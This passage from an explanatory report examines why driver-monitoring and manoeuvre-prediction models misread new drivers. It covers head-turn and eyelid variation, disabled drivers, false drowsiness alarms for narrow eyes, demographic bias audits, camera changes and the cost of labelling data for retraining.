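| Upper limit on the error for the new driver | 111% | 32% |
| Actual error for the new driver | 45% | 11% |

A bound of 111% doesn't help predict the error rate, which can't exceed 100%, and even the bound in the second column is three times the actual error. The bound is more useful for showing which quantities must be small for a model to work on a new driver. With raw angles, λ is large, so no single threshold suits both the training drivers and the new one. Recording ten thousand more people like the training drivers would only confirm that 30 degrees is right for them. The model needs a different input, a correction for the new driver, or a separate rule for that driver.

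*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that nobody can calculate the term λ without labels from the new driver. Two drivers might turn their heads 25 degrees equally often, one to check the mirror and the other to look at a child in the back seat. Their unlabelled head angles would show no difference, but any rule based on head angle alone would misread one of them.

Ben-David and colleagues illustrate their theory with a spam filter that is moved to a new user, and assume that users mostly agree on what spam is. Drivers would also mostly agree on what falling asleep is, but they don't all show the same outward signs of it, and a model can use only those signs.

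### How much ordinary drivers differ

Head movement varies between drivers about as much as the invented example supposes. *Investigating the correspondence between driver head position and glance location* (Lee, Muñoz and colleagues, 2018) analysed film of 21 people who switched a radio on and off while driving around Blacksburg, Virginia. Trained coders had marked where each person was looking in every frame. When looking at the centre stack, the panel that holds the radio, some drivers turned their heads well towards it, while two turned theirs only 1.05 and 2.16 degrees further than when looking at the road. The researchers call the first type owls, because owls have to turn their heads to look around, and the second type lizards, because lizards can move their eyes instead.

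They also trained detectors to infer the direction of a glance from the head alone, after rescaling every angle to the person's own average and spread, and tested them on drivers held out of training. On equal numbers of each kind of glance, the two detectors they tried on several parts of the car distinguished the right mirror from the road 87% and 90% of the time. For the instrument cluster, which is close to the line of sight, the figures were 56% and 66%. The researchers expect a detector to do worse for lizards, and recommend adding eye measurements or training a detector for each person. They were less sure that every driver is permanently one or the other, since the road and the task may also matter.

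In an earlier simulator study that Lee and colleagues cite, drivers turned their heads in at least 93% of glances at the left mirror, but in 65% or fewer of those at the rear-view mirror. This helps somewhat with anticipating manoeuvres, because models can use glances at the outside mirrors. But drivers turn their heads by very different amounts. *Differences between racing and non-racing drivers* compared 26 racing drivers with 34 others in a simulator. In corners, the two groups looked in nearly the same directions, but the racing drivers turned their heads almost twice as far. *Driver Head Movements in Left Outside Mirror Viewing* found that 25 people moved their heads sideways by between 1 and 13 centimetres when using the mirror to change lanes, with a median of about 4.

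Eyelids differ just as much between people. In *Individual differences in physiologic measures are stable across repeated exposures*, Chua, Yeo and colleagues (2014) kept 12 healthy young men awake for at least 26 hours on two occasions at least 75 days apart. For each measurement, they calculated the share of the total variation that came from differences between people rather than changes within the same person. A share of 1 would mean that each man was the same on both occasions. PERCLOS, a standard measure of drowsiness, is the percentage of time that the eyelid covers at least 80% of the pupil.

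| Measurement while sleep-deprived | Share of variation between people | Variation explained by the same measurement when rested |
|---|---|---|
| PERCLOS | 0.92 | under 0.01% |
| Brain waves, alpha band | 0.91 | 62% |
| Brain waves, theta band | 0.88 | 66% |
| Blink rate | 0.84 | 53% |
| Heart rate | 0.79 | 87% |
| Brain waves, delta band | 0.74 | 24% |
| The person's own rating of sleepiness | 0.58 | 18% |

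The last column matters for any system that corrects for the driver's normal state. A car can use a driver's rested heart rate to predict much of how that driver's heart rate will differ from other people's when tired. Rested PERCLOS did not help with this kind of prediction, because hardly anyone closes their eyes for long when rested. The men looked alike by day but differed greatly and consistently at night. Even weeks of camera data from an alert driver could therefore fail to show how far that driver's eyelids will droop after a night without sleep.

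*PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* counts the same stability as an advantage of PERCLOS, since a measurement that varies little within a person may show changes in sleepiness more clearly. That is reasonable for a system that already has data from the driver when sleepy, but it doesn't help one that has to apply the same cut-off to everyone.

The men in this study lay in bed in dim light rather than driving, and the researchers averaged five tests from each night, which smooths out short-term changes. Blinking can change considerably within a few minutes, according to *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index*. It also depends on the task, as people tend to blink more with extra listening and less during demanding visual work. Differences between people would therefore account for a smaller share of the variation in single minutes of driving than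 in whole-night averages.

In simulator studies, measurements of sleepiness depend heavily on the person. *Reaction of sleepiness indicators to partial sleep deprivation* (2010) had 13 people drive for six one-hour sessions, some after a full night's sleep and some after four hours of sleep. For most measurements, the differences between people "vastly exceeded" the effects of sleep loss, time of day and time at the wheel. The exceptions were the drivers' ratings of their own sleepiness and how much the car wandered in its lane. *Subjective sleepiness, simulated driving performance and blink duration* found that blink duration differed between people regardless of how sleepy they felt.

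### Following distance and braking

Most drivers keep fairly similar distances on ordinary motorways. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) found that people followed the vehicle ahead by 1.42 seconds on average, and about half of the drivers averaged between 1.3 and 1.6 seconds, a difference of about eight metres at 100 km/h.

In the truck experiment by Chen and colleagues, differences between drivers accounted for 52–77% of the variation in the main results. Most of the participants were under 30 and wore a virtual-reality headset, in which people tend to underestimate distances, so the share may be different on real roads. The same person can also drive quite differently from run to run, as happened in an experiment Chen and colleagues cite, in which people drove instrumented cars in a line at high speed. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026),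 in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, point out that researchers need repeated runs by the same people to tell such changes from lasting differences between drivers.

How people drive in routine traffic is a poor guide to how they drive in an emergency. In a simulator study reviewed by Chen and colleagues, Berghaus and colleagues fitted four car-following models to each driver separately. When an emergency startled the drivers, all four models predicted gentler braking than the drivers applied. So even a model fitted to one person can face a concept shift in that person's driving.

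Differences between drivers don't always reduce accuracy. Rodemerk (2017), in *Potential of Driving Style Adaptation for a Maneuver Prediction System*, recorded 30 people driving in Darmstadt and grouped them as sporty, medium or relaxed by the acceleration they tolerated. Adapting the prediction system to these groups improved it by more than 30% for some of the medium group's manoeuvres at stop and give-way signs, but made no appreciable difference at other junctions.

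### Why more drivers help more than more hours

Recording another hour from a person already in the training data is much cheaper than recruiting someone new, but it adds much less. Suppose a model has to learn a typical value, such as the average head angle at a mirror check. With n drivers and m mirror checks from each, the variance of the estimate is:

B/n + W/(n × m)

B is the variance between drivers and W is the variance within one driver. More hours increase m, which reduces only the W term. The B term shrinks only with more drivers.

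For *Cross-Source Prediction of a Visual Load Index from Vehicle Kinematic Features*, Mamat, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recorded 33 people on a 48-kilometre route and cut the recordings into 24,437 windows, about 740 per person. If differences between drivers accounted for half of the variation, an average over all these windows would be only about as precise as one over 66 independent windows. Doubling the hours recorded from the same 33 people would leave that number at about 66, while doubling the number of people would raise it to about 132.

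The researchers ran into this limit when they tried to predict, from the car's movements, how heavily the driver's eyes were occupied. Adding a description of each person's driving style raised the AUC from 0.589 to 0.633. To check whether the gain was real, they repeatedly resampled whole drivers, because windows from one driver are not independent evidence. The resulting range for the gain included zero. Although they had 24,437 windows, they could not tell whether driving style helped because the windows came from only 33 drivers.

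Recording more people also makes a training set more likely to include unusual drivers. Two of the 21 people filmed with the radio hardly moved their heads. If one driver in ten is like that, a random group of 11 training drivers has a 31% chance of including none of them, and a group of 20 has a 12% chance. With 60 drivers, the number in the main training set of Banerjee and colleagues, the chance is about 0.2%. A model trained only on drivers who move their heads may learn to ignore the eyes, because the head was enough for those drivers.

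More hours per driver still help in some cases. The formula concerns an average, but a drowsiness model also has to learn how one person changes between alert and tired, so it needs recordings of the same person in both states. Recordings from several days are also more useful than one long drive, because people vary from day to day.

The studies described so far each give results for one number of training drivers, so they don't show how quickly accuracy on new drivers improves as people are added. Researchers could plot the start of that learning curve with existing data by training on 5, 10, 15 and 20 of the 21 people in SEED-VIG, with the same total number of windows each time, and testing on the people left out. If accuracy were still rising at 20, the dataset would be too small to show how many drivers are enough.

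## What happens to drivers whose bodies, mobility or cars differ from the training data?

Adding more people to the training data helps drivers whose build or habits are merely uncommon. It helps much less when a driver's neck, hands or eyelids don't make the movement the model relies on, or when the car records that movement differently.

### Drivers who turn their heads less

Tonutti and colleagues give the example of a driver who cannot fully turn their head, whom an ordinary network would probably misread. *Experimental assessment of cervical ranges of motion and compensatory strategies* measured how far 97 people aged 21 to 53 could turn their heads. The average was 146 degrees from one side to the other, or about 73 degrees each way. A somewhat older subgroup of 30 managed about 10% less. People differed a lot (the standard deviation was 13 degrees), but one person's repeated turns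 differed by less than 2 degrees, so a correction for the individual could rely on a consistent measurement.

Nobody in that study was over 53. *Association between Age, Sex and Cervical Spine Sagittal Plane Motion* covers ages up to 75, but it measured nodding, not turning. People aged 66 to 75 could tilt their heads back 51 degrees, a quarter less than the 68 degrees for people aged 18 to 25. If the range for turning shrinks in the same proportion, a 70-year-old can still turn about 55 degrees each way, which is enough for the average mirror check of 40 degrees in the invented detector example.

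Checking the blind spot over the shoulder requires turning the head, and older drivers do it far less often than younger ones. In a simulator experiment described in *Use, perceptions, and benefits of automotive technologies among aging drivers*, drivers aged 65 to 75 checked the blind spot 41% of the time, compared with 86% for drivers aged 21 to 31. The older drivers also turned their heads less far when they checked. In a second experiment, on a real motorway, the rates were 24% for older drivers and 53% for younger drivers. At those motorway rates, a detector that relied on this check would miss about three-quarters of the older drivers' lane changes and nearly half of the younger drivers'.

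Stiff necks are probably only part of the reason. *Active training and driving-specific feedback improve older drivers' visual search* found that practice with feedback improved how older drivers looked around before changing lanes, so habit must also play a part. The researchers examined video from 15 seconds before the car began to move sideways, because earlier experiments had found mirror and blind-spot checks that early. The Brain4Cars clips cover only the last five seconds, so a model using them is not trained on the early checks of a driver who then waits for a gap.

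Slower head turns could also mislead a model. In *Head-neck rotational movements using DidRen laser test* (2019), Hage, Buisseret and colleagues had people turn their heads quickly between targets 30 degrees apart, and seniors performed worse than younger adults. A slow turn changes the frame-to-frame movement that the model by Tonutti and colleagues relies on, even if the head ends up at the same angle.

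If a driver never makes the look that a model relies on, adjusting for that driver's own average can't make up for it. The model needs other evidence, such as eye movements, the indicator or the car's drift within its lane. Blind-spot warning avoids the problem because it uses radar or cameras to monitor the neighbouring lane, so it doesn't depend on where the driver looks.

### Tremor, one-handed steering and hand controls

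*Data gathering disability and driving statistics summary report*, an older study, counted at least 1.9 million disabled drivers in Great Britain and estimated there might be more than 400,000 adapted vehicles. It found no difference in collision involvement between disabled drivers and the population as a whole.

Three quick searches in December 2026, one of a preprint server and two of the web, found no published test of how well driver monitoring or manoeuvre anticipation works for disabled drivers. This is only weak evidence that none exists. Stulce and Antin (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Disability on Drivers’ Equitable Use*, reviewed research on disability and driver assistance, keeping 43 of the 82 articles they screened. Driver monitoring was not one of their four search topics. They recommend that research begin with interviews, focus groups and surveys of disabled drivers.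 The errors described in the rest of this subsection are therefore inferred from how the models work, not measured.

Parkinson's disease can cause tremor, rigidity and slow movement. Stulce and Antin also list longer response times, and drowsiness caused by the disease or its medication. In a car that infers drowsiness from erratic steering, a tremor would add a small, continuous shake to the steering signal. Depending on how the software filters the signal, it might mistake the shake for a tired driver's corrections and give false alarms, or the shake might hide the long still spells that come before a tired driver's sudden corrections. Missing real drowsiness would be the worse error, since these drivers are more likely than most to become drowsy.

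Drivers who react more slowly need more distance to stop at a yellow light. If the driver in the earlier example took 1.5 seconds to react instead of one, they would need about 71 metres to stop instead of 63. A model trained on drivers who react faster might predict that this driver will stop comfortably from 65 metres away, when they would have to brake hard or drive through.

Correcting for the individual driver is also less reliable when that driver's abilities change. Stulce and Antin point out that a disabled person's abilities may vary from week to week or even hour to hour. A baseline that the car records in the morning could be wrong by the afternoon.

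One-handed steering is more likely to confuse camera systems that detect manual distraction. *Enhancing Cross-Dataset Performance of Distracted Driving Detection With Score Softmax Classifier* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, in which a network sorts images of the driver into classes such as safe driving, phoning, texting and drinking. If a driver can't use one arm after a stroke or an amputation, the images show only one hand on the wheel. The network may misclassify an arm resting in the lap as texting for the whole journey.

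Steering aids can also change what steering data shows about the driver. Nacpil, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Surface Electromyography-controlled Pedestrian Collision Avoidance*, built an aid for people who steer with one arm. An armband measures the electrical activity of the driver's muscles, and the system uses the readings to turn the wheel quickly. In a simulator, drivers avoided pedestrians about as well with the armband as with ordinary steering. With such an aid, the wheel angle depends partly on the software, so a model that infers drowsiness or driving style from steering would attribute some of the software's behaviour to the driver.

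Hand controls replace the pedals with a lever. BraunAbility's *Disabled driver*, a supplier's guide, explains that one hand must stay on the lever to accelerate and brake, so the driver steers with the other, often using a knob on the wheel. A camera aimed at the footwell would record no useful movement. A model trained on pedal users may learn that braking follows a short pause while the foot moves from the accelerator to the brake. With a lever, that pause may be much shorter or absent, and the model would then predict braking late or not at all. Kia's *Limitations of Forward Attention Warning* lists a driver's grip on the steering wheel among the things that can block the cabin camera, and a hand on a steering knob could do the same in many bends.

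### Narrow eyes and false sleep alarms

In July 2022 the owner of an Xpeng, a Chinese electric car, complained that because his eyes are small, the car's monitoring system kept warning him that he was distracted or asleep. Yicai Global's *Driver monitoring systems need to be optimized to detect small eyes* reported that Chang Yan, a car blogger, had the same trouble with cars from General Motors, Voyah and Nio, and that the Voyah blew cold air at his face in winter to keep him awake.

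Some drivers also lost points. According to CnEVPost, Xpeng gives each owner 100 points a year, deducts some for risky behaviour, and makes anyone who reaches zero retake a safety test. OECD's *AI Driver Monitoring Systems Misclassify Drivers with Small Eyes as Drowsy* (2022) records that the false alarms led to penalties. Notebookcheck's *Small-eyed electric car drivers suffer safety score deductions* reported that Xpeng said it was addressing the complaint and that Nio had set up a working group.

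A similar complaint about a Xiaomi SU7 Max appeared in June 2025. Must Share News' *AI mistakenly flags man in China for driving while fatigued* describes a man who borrowed his sister's car and sometimes received more than 20 alerts in one trip. Xiaomi's customer service called this a normal response and said he could turn the feature off, though it advised against it.

These anecdotes don't show how many drivers have the problem. The Xiaomi case is the most informative, because the man's sister had no such trouble in the same car and the alarm stopped whenever he forced his eyes wide open. This suggests that the software compared how far his eyes were open with a fixed cut-off, although he suspected that sunlight contributed.

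Chang blamed software developed around European and American faces, which may be right for some systems. But Xpeng, Nio, Voyah and Xiaomi are Chinese companies. Either they used software trained elsewhere, or a system that suits the average Chinese driver also fails for drivers whose eyes are much narrower than average.

A fixed cut-off can fail for drivers with narrower eyes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system divides the height of the eye opening by its width and treats anything below 0.20 as closing. A driver whose open eyes measure 0.30 has to close them by a third before the system reacts, but a driver whose open eyes measure 0.18 sets it off constantly. Setting the cut-off at two-thirds of each driver's own open-eye value lowers the second driver's cut-off to 0.12 and stops the constant alarm. The system would still make more mistakes with the second driver, because a measurement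 error of 0.03 is 17% of that driver's open-eye value and 10% of the first driver's.

The same correction would work for an eyelid that droops by a constant amount, but less well if a medical condition makes the lid sink further as the day goes on, because the camera would record much the same change as in a driver getting sleepy.

Other drivers wear things that hide their eyes from the system. Kia lists sunglasses, thick glasses, glasses that block infrared light and an eye patch among the conditions in which its system may fail, along with heavy eye make-up and a driver who is too tall or too short. The manual for the 2025 Nissan Leaf has a similar list that includes eyes narrowed against the sun. Glasses are too common to treat as an exception. *Challenges of Driver Drowsiness Prediction* (2021) reports that 37% of Australians wear prescription glasses full-time, but only 47% of studies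 that use the driver's face or behaviour report including people with glasses. Many studies don't report participants' ethnicity either.

### Audits by ethnicity and gender

Researchers at the company Catalink presented the widest audit of these gaps at CBMI 2026, a conference in Toulouse. *Who does drowsiness detection protect?*, published by ALFIE, the European research project that the work belongs to, summarises the results. The team tested five public drowsiness-detection models and one of its own, each on the full camera image and on the face alone, for 12 configurations in total. The test set had about 2,000 still images from three public driving datasets, half showing alert drivers and half showing drowsy ones. Five people labelled every image for the driver's apparent ethnicity (in six categories), apparent gender, glasses and facial hair, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements.

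In every configuration, the F1 score for the best-served ethnic group was between 27 and 42 points higher than for the worst-served group. African and Middle Eastern drivers most often had the lowest scores. On a test set that is half drowsy, guessing scores about 50, so a gap of 42 points can be the difference between a nearly perfect detector and one that guesses.

The other gaps were smaller. Counting only statistically significant differences, the models did worse for people with glasses in nine of the 12 configurations, better for bearded drivers in nine, and better for men than for women in seven. A beard does not make tiredness easier to spot, so the researchers suspect that the models had learned accidental patterns in their training data. The bearded drivers were presumably nearly all men, so the effect of beards may explain part of the gender gap.

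One model missed 31% of the drowsy women and 15% of the drowsy men, a difference that didn't show in its overall accuracy. Overall accuracy can hide such a difference if the model wrongly flags more of the alert men than the alert women. For example, if it flagged 5% of alert women and 21% of alert men, and there were as many alert images as drowsy ones, it would be right 82% of the time for both sexes, yet drowsy women would be about twice as likely to get no warning. Averaging the gaps into one fairness score was also misleading, because the two models that looked fairest were close to guessing for everybody.

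Chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of six groups. If each group had about 330 images and a model were right 75% of the time for all of them, the expected gap would be about 6 percentage points, far less than the audit found. The team also ran a permutation test on every gap, randomly reassigning the group labels many times to see how often so large a gap appeared. But if a group's images came from only a few drivers, the gap could partly reflect those individuals, and a test that shuffled single images would overstate the evidence for a difference between groups.

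The datasets could also explain part of the difference between ethnic groups. Earlier in 2026, the same team (Lamprou, Christodoulou and Avgerinakis, *Driver Drowsiness Detection on the Edge*) found that two public models both scored 100% on one drowsiness dataset but 69% and 73% on another. If most drivers of one ethnicity came from one dataset, a difference between cameras would look like a difference between ethnic groups.

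The audit used still images, in which a blink looks the same as a closed eye, while production systems use several seconds of video. None of the six models is known to run in a car on sale. The annotators judged ethnicity by appearance and did not label skin tone or eye shape, so the audit can't show which feature caused the errors.

An earlier audit, *The Dangers of Drowsiness Detection* (Grzelak and Brandao, 2021), did use video. It tested a model that uses blinks to classify people as alert, low in vigilance or drowsy, on videos that 60 people had recorded of themselves. The model correctly classified 59% of the videos of people held out of training, but only 50% of those of Middle Eastern people and 57% of those of people the dataset calls Indo-Aryan and Dravidian. It labelled 88% of the Middle Eastern group's low-vigilance examples as drowsy, compared with 20% to 43% for Caucasian, Hispanic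 and East Asian people, which would mean more false alarms in a car.

The gender gap was reversed in this audit, with the model right on 70% of the women's videos and 58% of the men's, although there were only nine women. The researchers traced part of the gap to blink detection. They found heavy facial hair, shade over the eyes or dark skin in 24 of the 51 men, and many men touched their faces, all of which could make the software miss blinks. The two audits are therefore evidence that such gaps are common, but not that models are always less accurate for women or bearded men.

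Skin tone is the longest-suspected cause of lower accuracy. *Detecting inter-sectional accuracy differences in driver drowsiness detection algorithms* (2019) took models trained on two public datasets and tested them on a more representative group with darker skin. The models were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Models trained on a third dataset did better overall but failed systematically on certain groups. The test does not isolate skin tone, because the camera and lighting can also differ between datasets.

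Errors may begin before a model judges drowsiness, in the software that locates the eyes, nose and mouth. *Auditing Demographic Bias in Facial Landmark Detection for Fair Human-Robot Interaction* (Parte, Valle and colleagues, 2026) describes demographic bias in this step as unexplored, although researchers have studied it widely in later steps of facial analysis. The manoeuvre model by Tonutti and colleagues also depends on this step.

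### A different car, a different camera

A driver can also become new to a model by changing cars. If the outside mirror is half a metre to the side of the driver's eyes and 60 centimetres ahead, looking at it takes a turn of about 40 degrees. For a taller driver who sits 15 centimetres further back, the turn is about 34 degrees. A camera on the steering column and one beside the windscreen would also give different angles for the same head position, and at large angles an eye may be hidden from one of them.

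Steering signals also differ between cars. In a car with a steering ratio of 16 to 1, the driver turns the steering wheel 32 degrees to turn the front wheels two degrees. With a ratio of 12 to 1, it takes 24 degrees. A model with a threshold of 30 degrees would detect this turn in the first car and miss it in the second. The carmaker can easily fix this because it knows the ratio and can convert the steering wheel angle to the front wheel angle.

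Images are harder to convert because everything in the cabin changes at once. Duan and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers trained a network on one public collection of images of distracted drivers, from a competition by the insurer State Farm, and tested it on another, from the American University in Cairo. The network was almost useless on the Cairo images, and training on those and testing on State Farm's failed too. The 100-Driver paper, which presents a larger set of images of distracted drivers (unrelated to the Changchun recordings of driving style), reports similar failures when models were moved between camera angles, vehicles and types of image. One explanation is that the networks learn the background, such as the windows, the rear-view mirror and the control panel, instead of what the driver is doing.

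Duan and colleagues tried to prevent this by making the network's predictions less confident. In an ordinary classifier, the class probabilities add up to 1, and training pushes the probability of the right class towards 1. Their network gives each class its own score, independent of the others. The target score is a bell curve whose centre and width change at random from one training step to the next, so the network never has a fixed target to memorise. Accuracy across datasets rose by 21.3% on State Farm, 11.9% on Cairo and 18.8% on 100-Driver. These gains are large, but they started from a very low level, and a network that went from 40% to 59% would still be wrong about two times in five.

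Cutting out the background can help even more. Lamprou and colleagues tested a public model on images of yawning drivers. It classified 65% of the full images correctly, and 96% after they cropped each image to the face and increased its contrast. A second model's accuracy rose from 52% to 86%. But the large gaps between ethnic groups in the later audit remained when the models received only faces.

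A new camera set-up can lower a model's scores more than new people do. Florez-Zela trained six models to classify eyes in infrared images as open or closed, and scored them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The models scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on new people from the same collection, but between 0.21 and 0.78 on a second collection, filmed in natural settings outside cars. Only about 4% of the frames in the second collection were blinks, so labelling every frame "open" would have scored about 0.49, more than twice the worst result. The two collections define the closed class slightly differently, which accounts for some of the loss. Training the models from scratch on people from the second collection raised one model's score by 0.48 and lowered another's by 0.04.

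Models that anticipate drivers' manoeuvres have the same weakness, as Tonutti and colleagues found when they moved their model from real cars to a simulator with the mirrors, windows and camera in different places.

### When more recordings would help

Training minimises the average error, so it gives little weight to small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the training data, cutting its error rate from 30% to 10% lowers the average by only 0.2 points. Recording more people from that group, or giving their errors more weight in training, can fix this as long as the sensors pick up a usable signal from these drivers.

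| Driver or car | What the sensors record | Would more such recordings help? |
|---|---|---|
| A face of a type that is rare in the data, with the eyes in plain view | The usual signal, with an unfamiliar appearance | Yes |
| Another car or camera position | The same movements at other angles, against another background | Yes, if they come from many different cars |
| Naturally narrow eyes and a fixed cut-off | An open eye with the same reading as another person's drooping one | Not alone; the system also needs the driver's own open-eye value |
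| Hand controls | One hand off the wheel and no foot on the pedals | Only if the model also has a way to know about the controls |
| Glasses that block infrared, or a blind-spot check that the driver never makes | Nothing useful | No; the system needs another signal |

The gaps between ethnic groups are harder to place in this table. The audit team argues that a shortage of examples can't explain the results for Middle Eastern drivers, because they were one of the largest groups in the test images. A large test group makes the measured gap more trustworthy, but it doesn't show how many Middle Eastern faces were in the training data.

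Grzelak and Brandao came closer to testing this by removing one group at a time from the training data. Accuracy for East Asian people fell from 67% to 48% when they were left out, as one would expect if examples matter, but accuracy for Middle Eastern people rose from 50% to 63% when they were left out. With three videos per person, the fall is four videos out of 21 and the rise is three out of 24, so neither is strong evidence. A larger experiment would add people from one group to the training data a few at a time. If the accuracy gap closed, those faces had been too rare, but if it stayed the same, the cause would more likely be the camera, the labels or the choice of inputs.

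When a signal is missing, a car may have to use a different sensor. ALFIE notes that the European rule on drowsiness warnings does not require a camera, and that many of these warnings rely on steering. According to Notebookcheck, Chang Yan at first had no trouble with Tesla's Autopilot, which checked for his hands on the wheel and not his eyes. A driver with a tremor might instead need the car to switch from steering to a camera.

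## Why not simply retrain on the new driver's own labelled data?

The most direct way to help a driver the model misreads is to record that person, label the recordings and train the model further on them. In principle this can correct any kind of shift, including concept shift, because the labels show what a long blink or a small head turn means for this driver. The gap between mixed-driver and new-driver scores is an optimistic estimate of the benefit.

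The difficulty is getting the labels, and it varies greatly from task to task.

### What a drowsiness label costs

The easiest label to collect is the driver's own rating on the nine-step Karolinska Sleepiness Scale. In a study by Jeong and colleagues, pilots heard a beep every minute and had ten seconds to enter their rating on a keypad. When tested on pilots left out of training, the network trained on these ratings could usually tell alert from drowsy, but it was little better than guessing at distinguishing five levels of drowsiness. The researchers attribute this to the ratings, which they describe as biased differently in each person.

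Such a bias matters more when the levels are finer. Suppose two pilots are equally sleepy, but one always gives a rating one point higher. The two-level version counts 1 to 6 as alert and 7 to 9 as drowsy, so the pilots get different labels only when the lower rating is 6. The five-level version groups the ratings as 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9, so their labels differ when the lower rating is 2, 4, 6 or 8, half of the possible cases. The bias is probably only part of the explanation, because five levels are harder to tell apart anyway and brain waves differ between people.

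Retraining on one driver's own ratings would avoid some of this, because the model would learn how that driver uses the scale. But it would also learn the driver's misjudgements. *Drowsiness and Decision Making During Long Drives*, from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, describes a simulated drive of about three hours in which people's ratings agreed only moderately with a measurement of their eyes. When drivers rated their drowsiness as low, the eye measurement put 75% of them at moderate or high. The foundation's fact sheet on the study, *Drowsiness and Decision Making* (2023), reports that drivers also rated their drowsiness as low on a quarter of the occasions when their eyes were shut for more than 15 seconds in a minute. A model trained on such ratings would treat long eye closure as normal for that driver and give no warning.

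Some people overestimated their drowsiness, and the eye measurement has its own errors, so the ratings weren't always what was wrong. In *Subjective sleepiness, simulated driving performance and blink duration*, ten shift workers drove a simulator for two hours in the morning, once after a normal night's sleep and once after a night shift. Drivers who gave the same self-rating differed a lot in how far the car wandered and how long they blinked. Either their bodies react differently to the same sleepiness or they use the scale differently, and their ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

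European regulators accept self-ratings with some caution. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341*, which sets the tests for drowsiness warnings, lets carmakers validate a system against ratings that participants give about every five minutes. If the system gives no warning and a participant's successive ratings are 7, 8 and 6, the carmaker must discard that test because the ratings are probably unreliable.

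Trained observers are an alternative, but they take far more work. *Convergent validity of video-based observer rating of drowsiness* (Uchiyama, Sawai and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Toyota and its research companies in which people drove a simulator between about 10:00 and 16:30. Three raters independently scored every five-second clip of the drivers' faces. Each driver produced two hours of video, so the rating alone took at least six hours per driver and more than 73,000 scores in total. Seven of the 24 people recruited could not be used in the analysis because their sleepiness did not vary enough during the day.

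The observers' scores agreed well with the self-ratings, with an average within-person correlation of about 0.76, but the researchers call their method time-consuming and labour-intensive. To reduce the work, Kundinger and colleagues had two people rate only one minute in every five and settle their disagreements by discussion. In *Data Fusion to Develop a Driver Drowsiness Detection System*, labelling also takes less work but still requires two trained operators, whose ratings are averaged with the driver's own every ten minutes.

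### Real sleepiness on real roads

Labelling is even harder in traffic. In *Observer Rated Sleepiness and Real Road Driving* (Anund, Fors and colleagues, 2013), 24 people drove a Swedish motorway three times in a day and night, for nearly two and a half hours each time. A safety monitor sat beside the driver with a second set of controls, and an observer in the back rated the driver's sleepiness every five minutes. Completing all three drives takes more than 14 hours of staff time per driver, and only seven of the 24 finished the night drive.

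The observers' ratings also missed most of the changes. The researchers grouped the drivers' own ratings into three levels, and these rose by a level 89 times. The observer's rating of the driver's face and body rose with them 15 of those times (17%). The two ratings agreed 73% of the time on whether sleepiness had risen, fallen or stayed the same, but an observer who always wrote "no change" would have agreed 82% of the time. The observers could hear the drivers say their ratings aloud, which should have made agreement easier.

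Asking car owners to drive while sleepy to collect labelled data is also unsafe. Slides from VTTI (2015), an American transport research institute, report that staff in one night-time motorway study had to take 42% of the drivers off the road for dangerous sleepiness between 01:00 and 04:30. For tests on real roads, the European Commission requires a safety backup, such as another driver with a second set of pedals. Once the backup has stepped in, the participant may not drive any further in the test.

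Waiting for drowsiness to cause a crash is no better, since most drivers will go years without one. For the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy Driving Crashes*, researchers used recordings from a large study of everyday driving to identify drowsy drivers by how long their eyes were shut in the three minutes before each crash. This works across a large population, but an individual car will usually have no crash to learn from.

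Anund and colleagues and Uchiyama and colleagues both excluded people who needed glasses to drive from their studies, although such drivers are among those camera systems misread most often.

### What a distraction label costs

For visual distraction, the label is where the driver was looking, and someone has to mark it on the video. For the ALFIE audit, seven people worked on the labels for about 2,000 still images, as many frames as there are in just over a minute of video at 30 frames a second. Annotators can work much faster by marking a whole glance at once instead of every frame, but someone still has to watch the video.

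Once the direction of gaze is known, distraction can be judged by timing. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) on distraction warnings, a driver is distracted after looking well below the road, roughly 30 degrees or more below eye level, for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or above, or for 6 seconds at lower speeds down to 20 km/h. A new driver would therefore need to supply only examples of gaze, and could do so in a minute or two while parked by looking at the road, the mirrors and the radio on request. These are probably the easiest useful labels to collect in driver monitoring, although they would not cover reflections, sunglasses or a slouched posture later in the trip. Collecting them also relies on drivers to co-operate, and Hasenjäger and colleagues list the attention and effort required as the drawbacks of any personalisation that drivers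 do themselves.

Annotators can't label cognitive distraction this way, because they can't reliably see it on video. Researchers can give drivers a mental task and use the task as the label, but a carmaker can't reasonably do this with its customers.

### First drives, shared cars and approved software

Even a driver willing to supply labels would need protection before the labels existed. The European rules give a distraction warning system one minute of driving at 20 km/h or more to calibrate. A drowsiness warning system must start monitoring within five minutes of the car reaching the system's activation speed, which can be at most 70 km/h. Some systems have a learning phase, and the official test ignores their results during that phase for up to 30 minutes. A driver who sets off rested will give the system no examples of drowsiness, labelled or unlabelled, in that half hour.

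A car that several people drive would have to identify the driver before it could use a personal model. The European Commission's distraction rules allow a camera but forbid the system from identifying the person, and its drowsiness rules exclude biometric information, including facial recognition, from normal operation. A key or a phone could select the model instead, but family members often swap keys. The driver of a hire car may be gone before anyone could label the first trip.

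Computing power in the car is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Hasenjäger and colleagues attribute the recent growth of personalised assistance partly to faster on-board computers. But retraining a large network still takes more computation than adjusting a few settings, and Jeong and colleagues say the long training time of their own network is a problem for real use. A carmaker could retrain the network on its own servers, but then the recordings would have to leave the car.

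Approval may be the harder problem. To get a drowsiness warning approved, a carmaker tests one version on at least ten people and submits the results. If the version in the car differs from the one in an earlier research test, the carmaker has to document the link between them and recalculate the results. Inspectors can also check the software's integrity at roadworthiness tests. The rules allow some adaptation, because they describe the learning phase as a calibration of the system's parameters to the driver. They do not specify how far adaptation can go before the car contains a different system from the approved one. If retraining on a driver's mislabelled data made the model worse, the car would be running a version that nobody had tested.

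### What European law lets the warning systems keep

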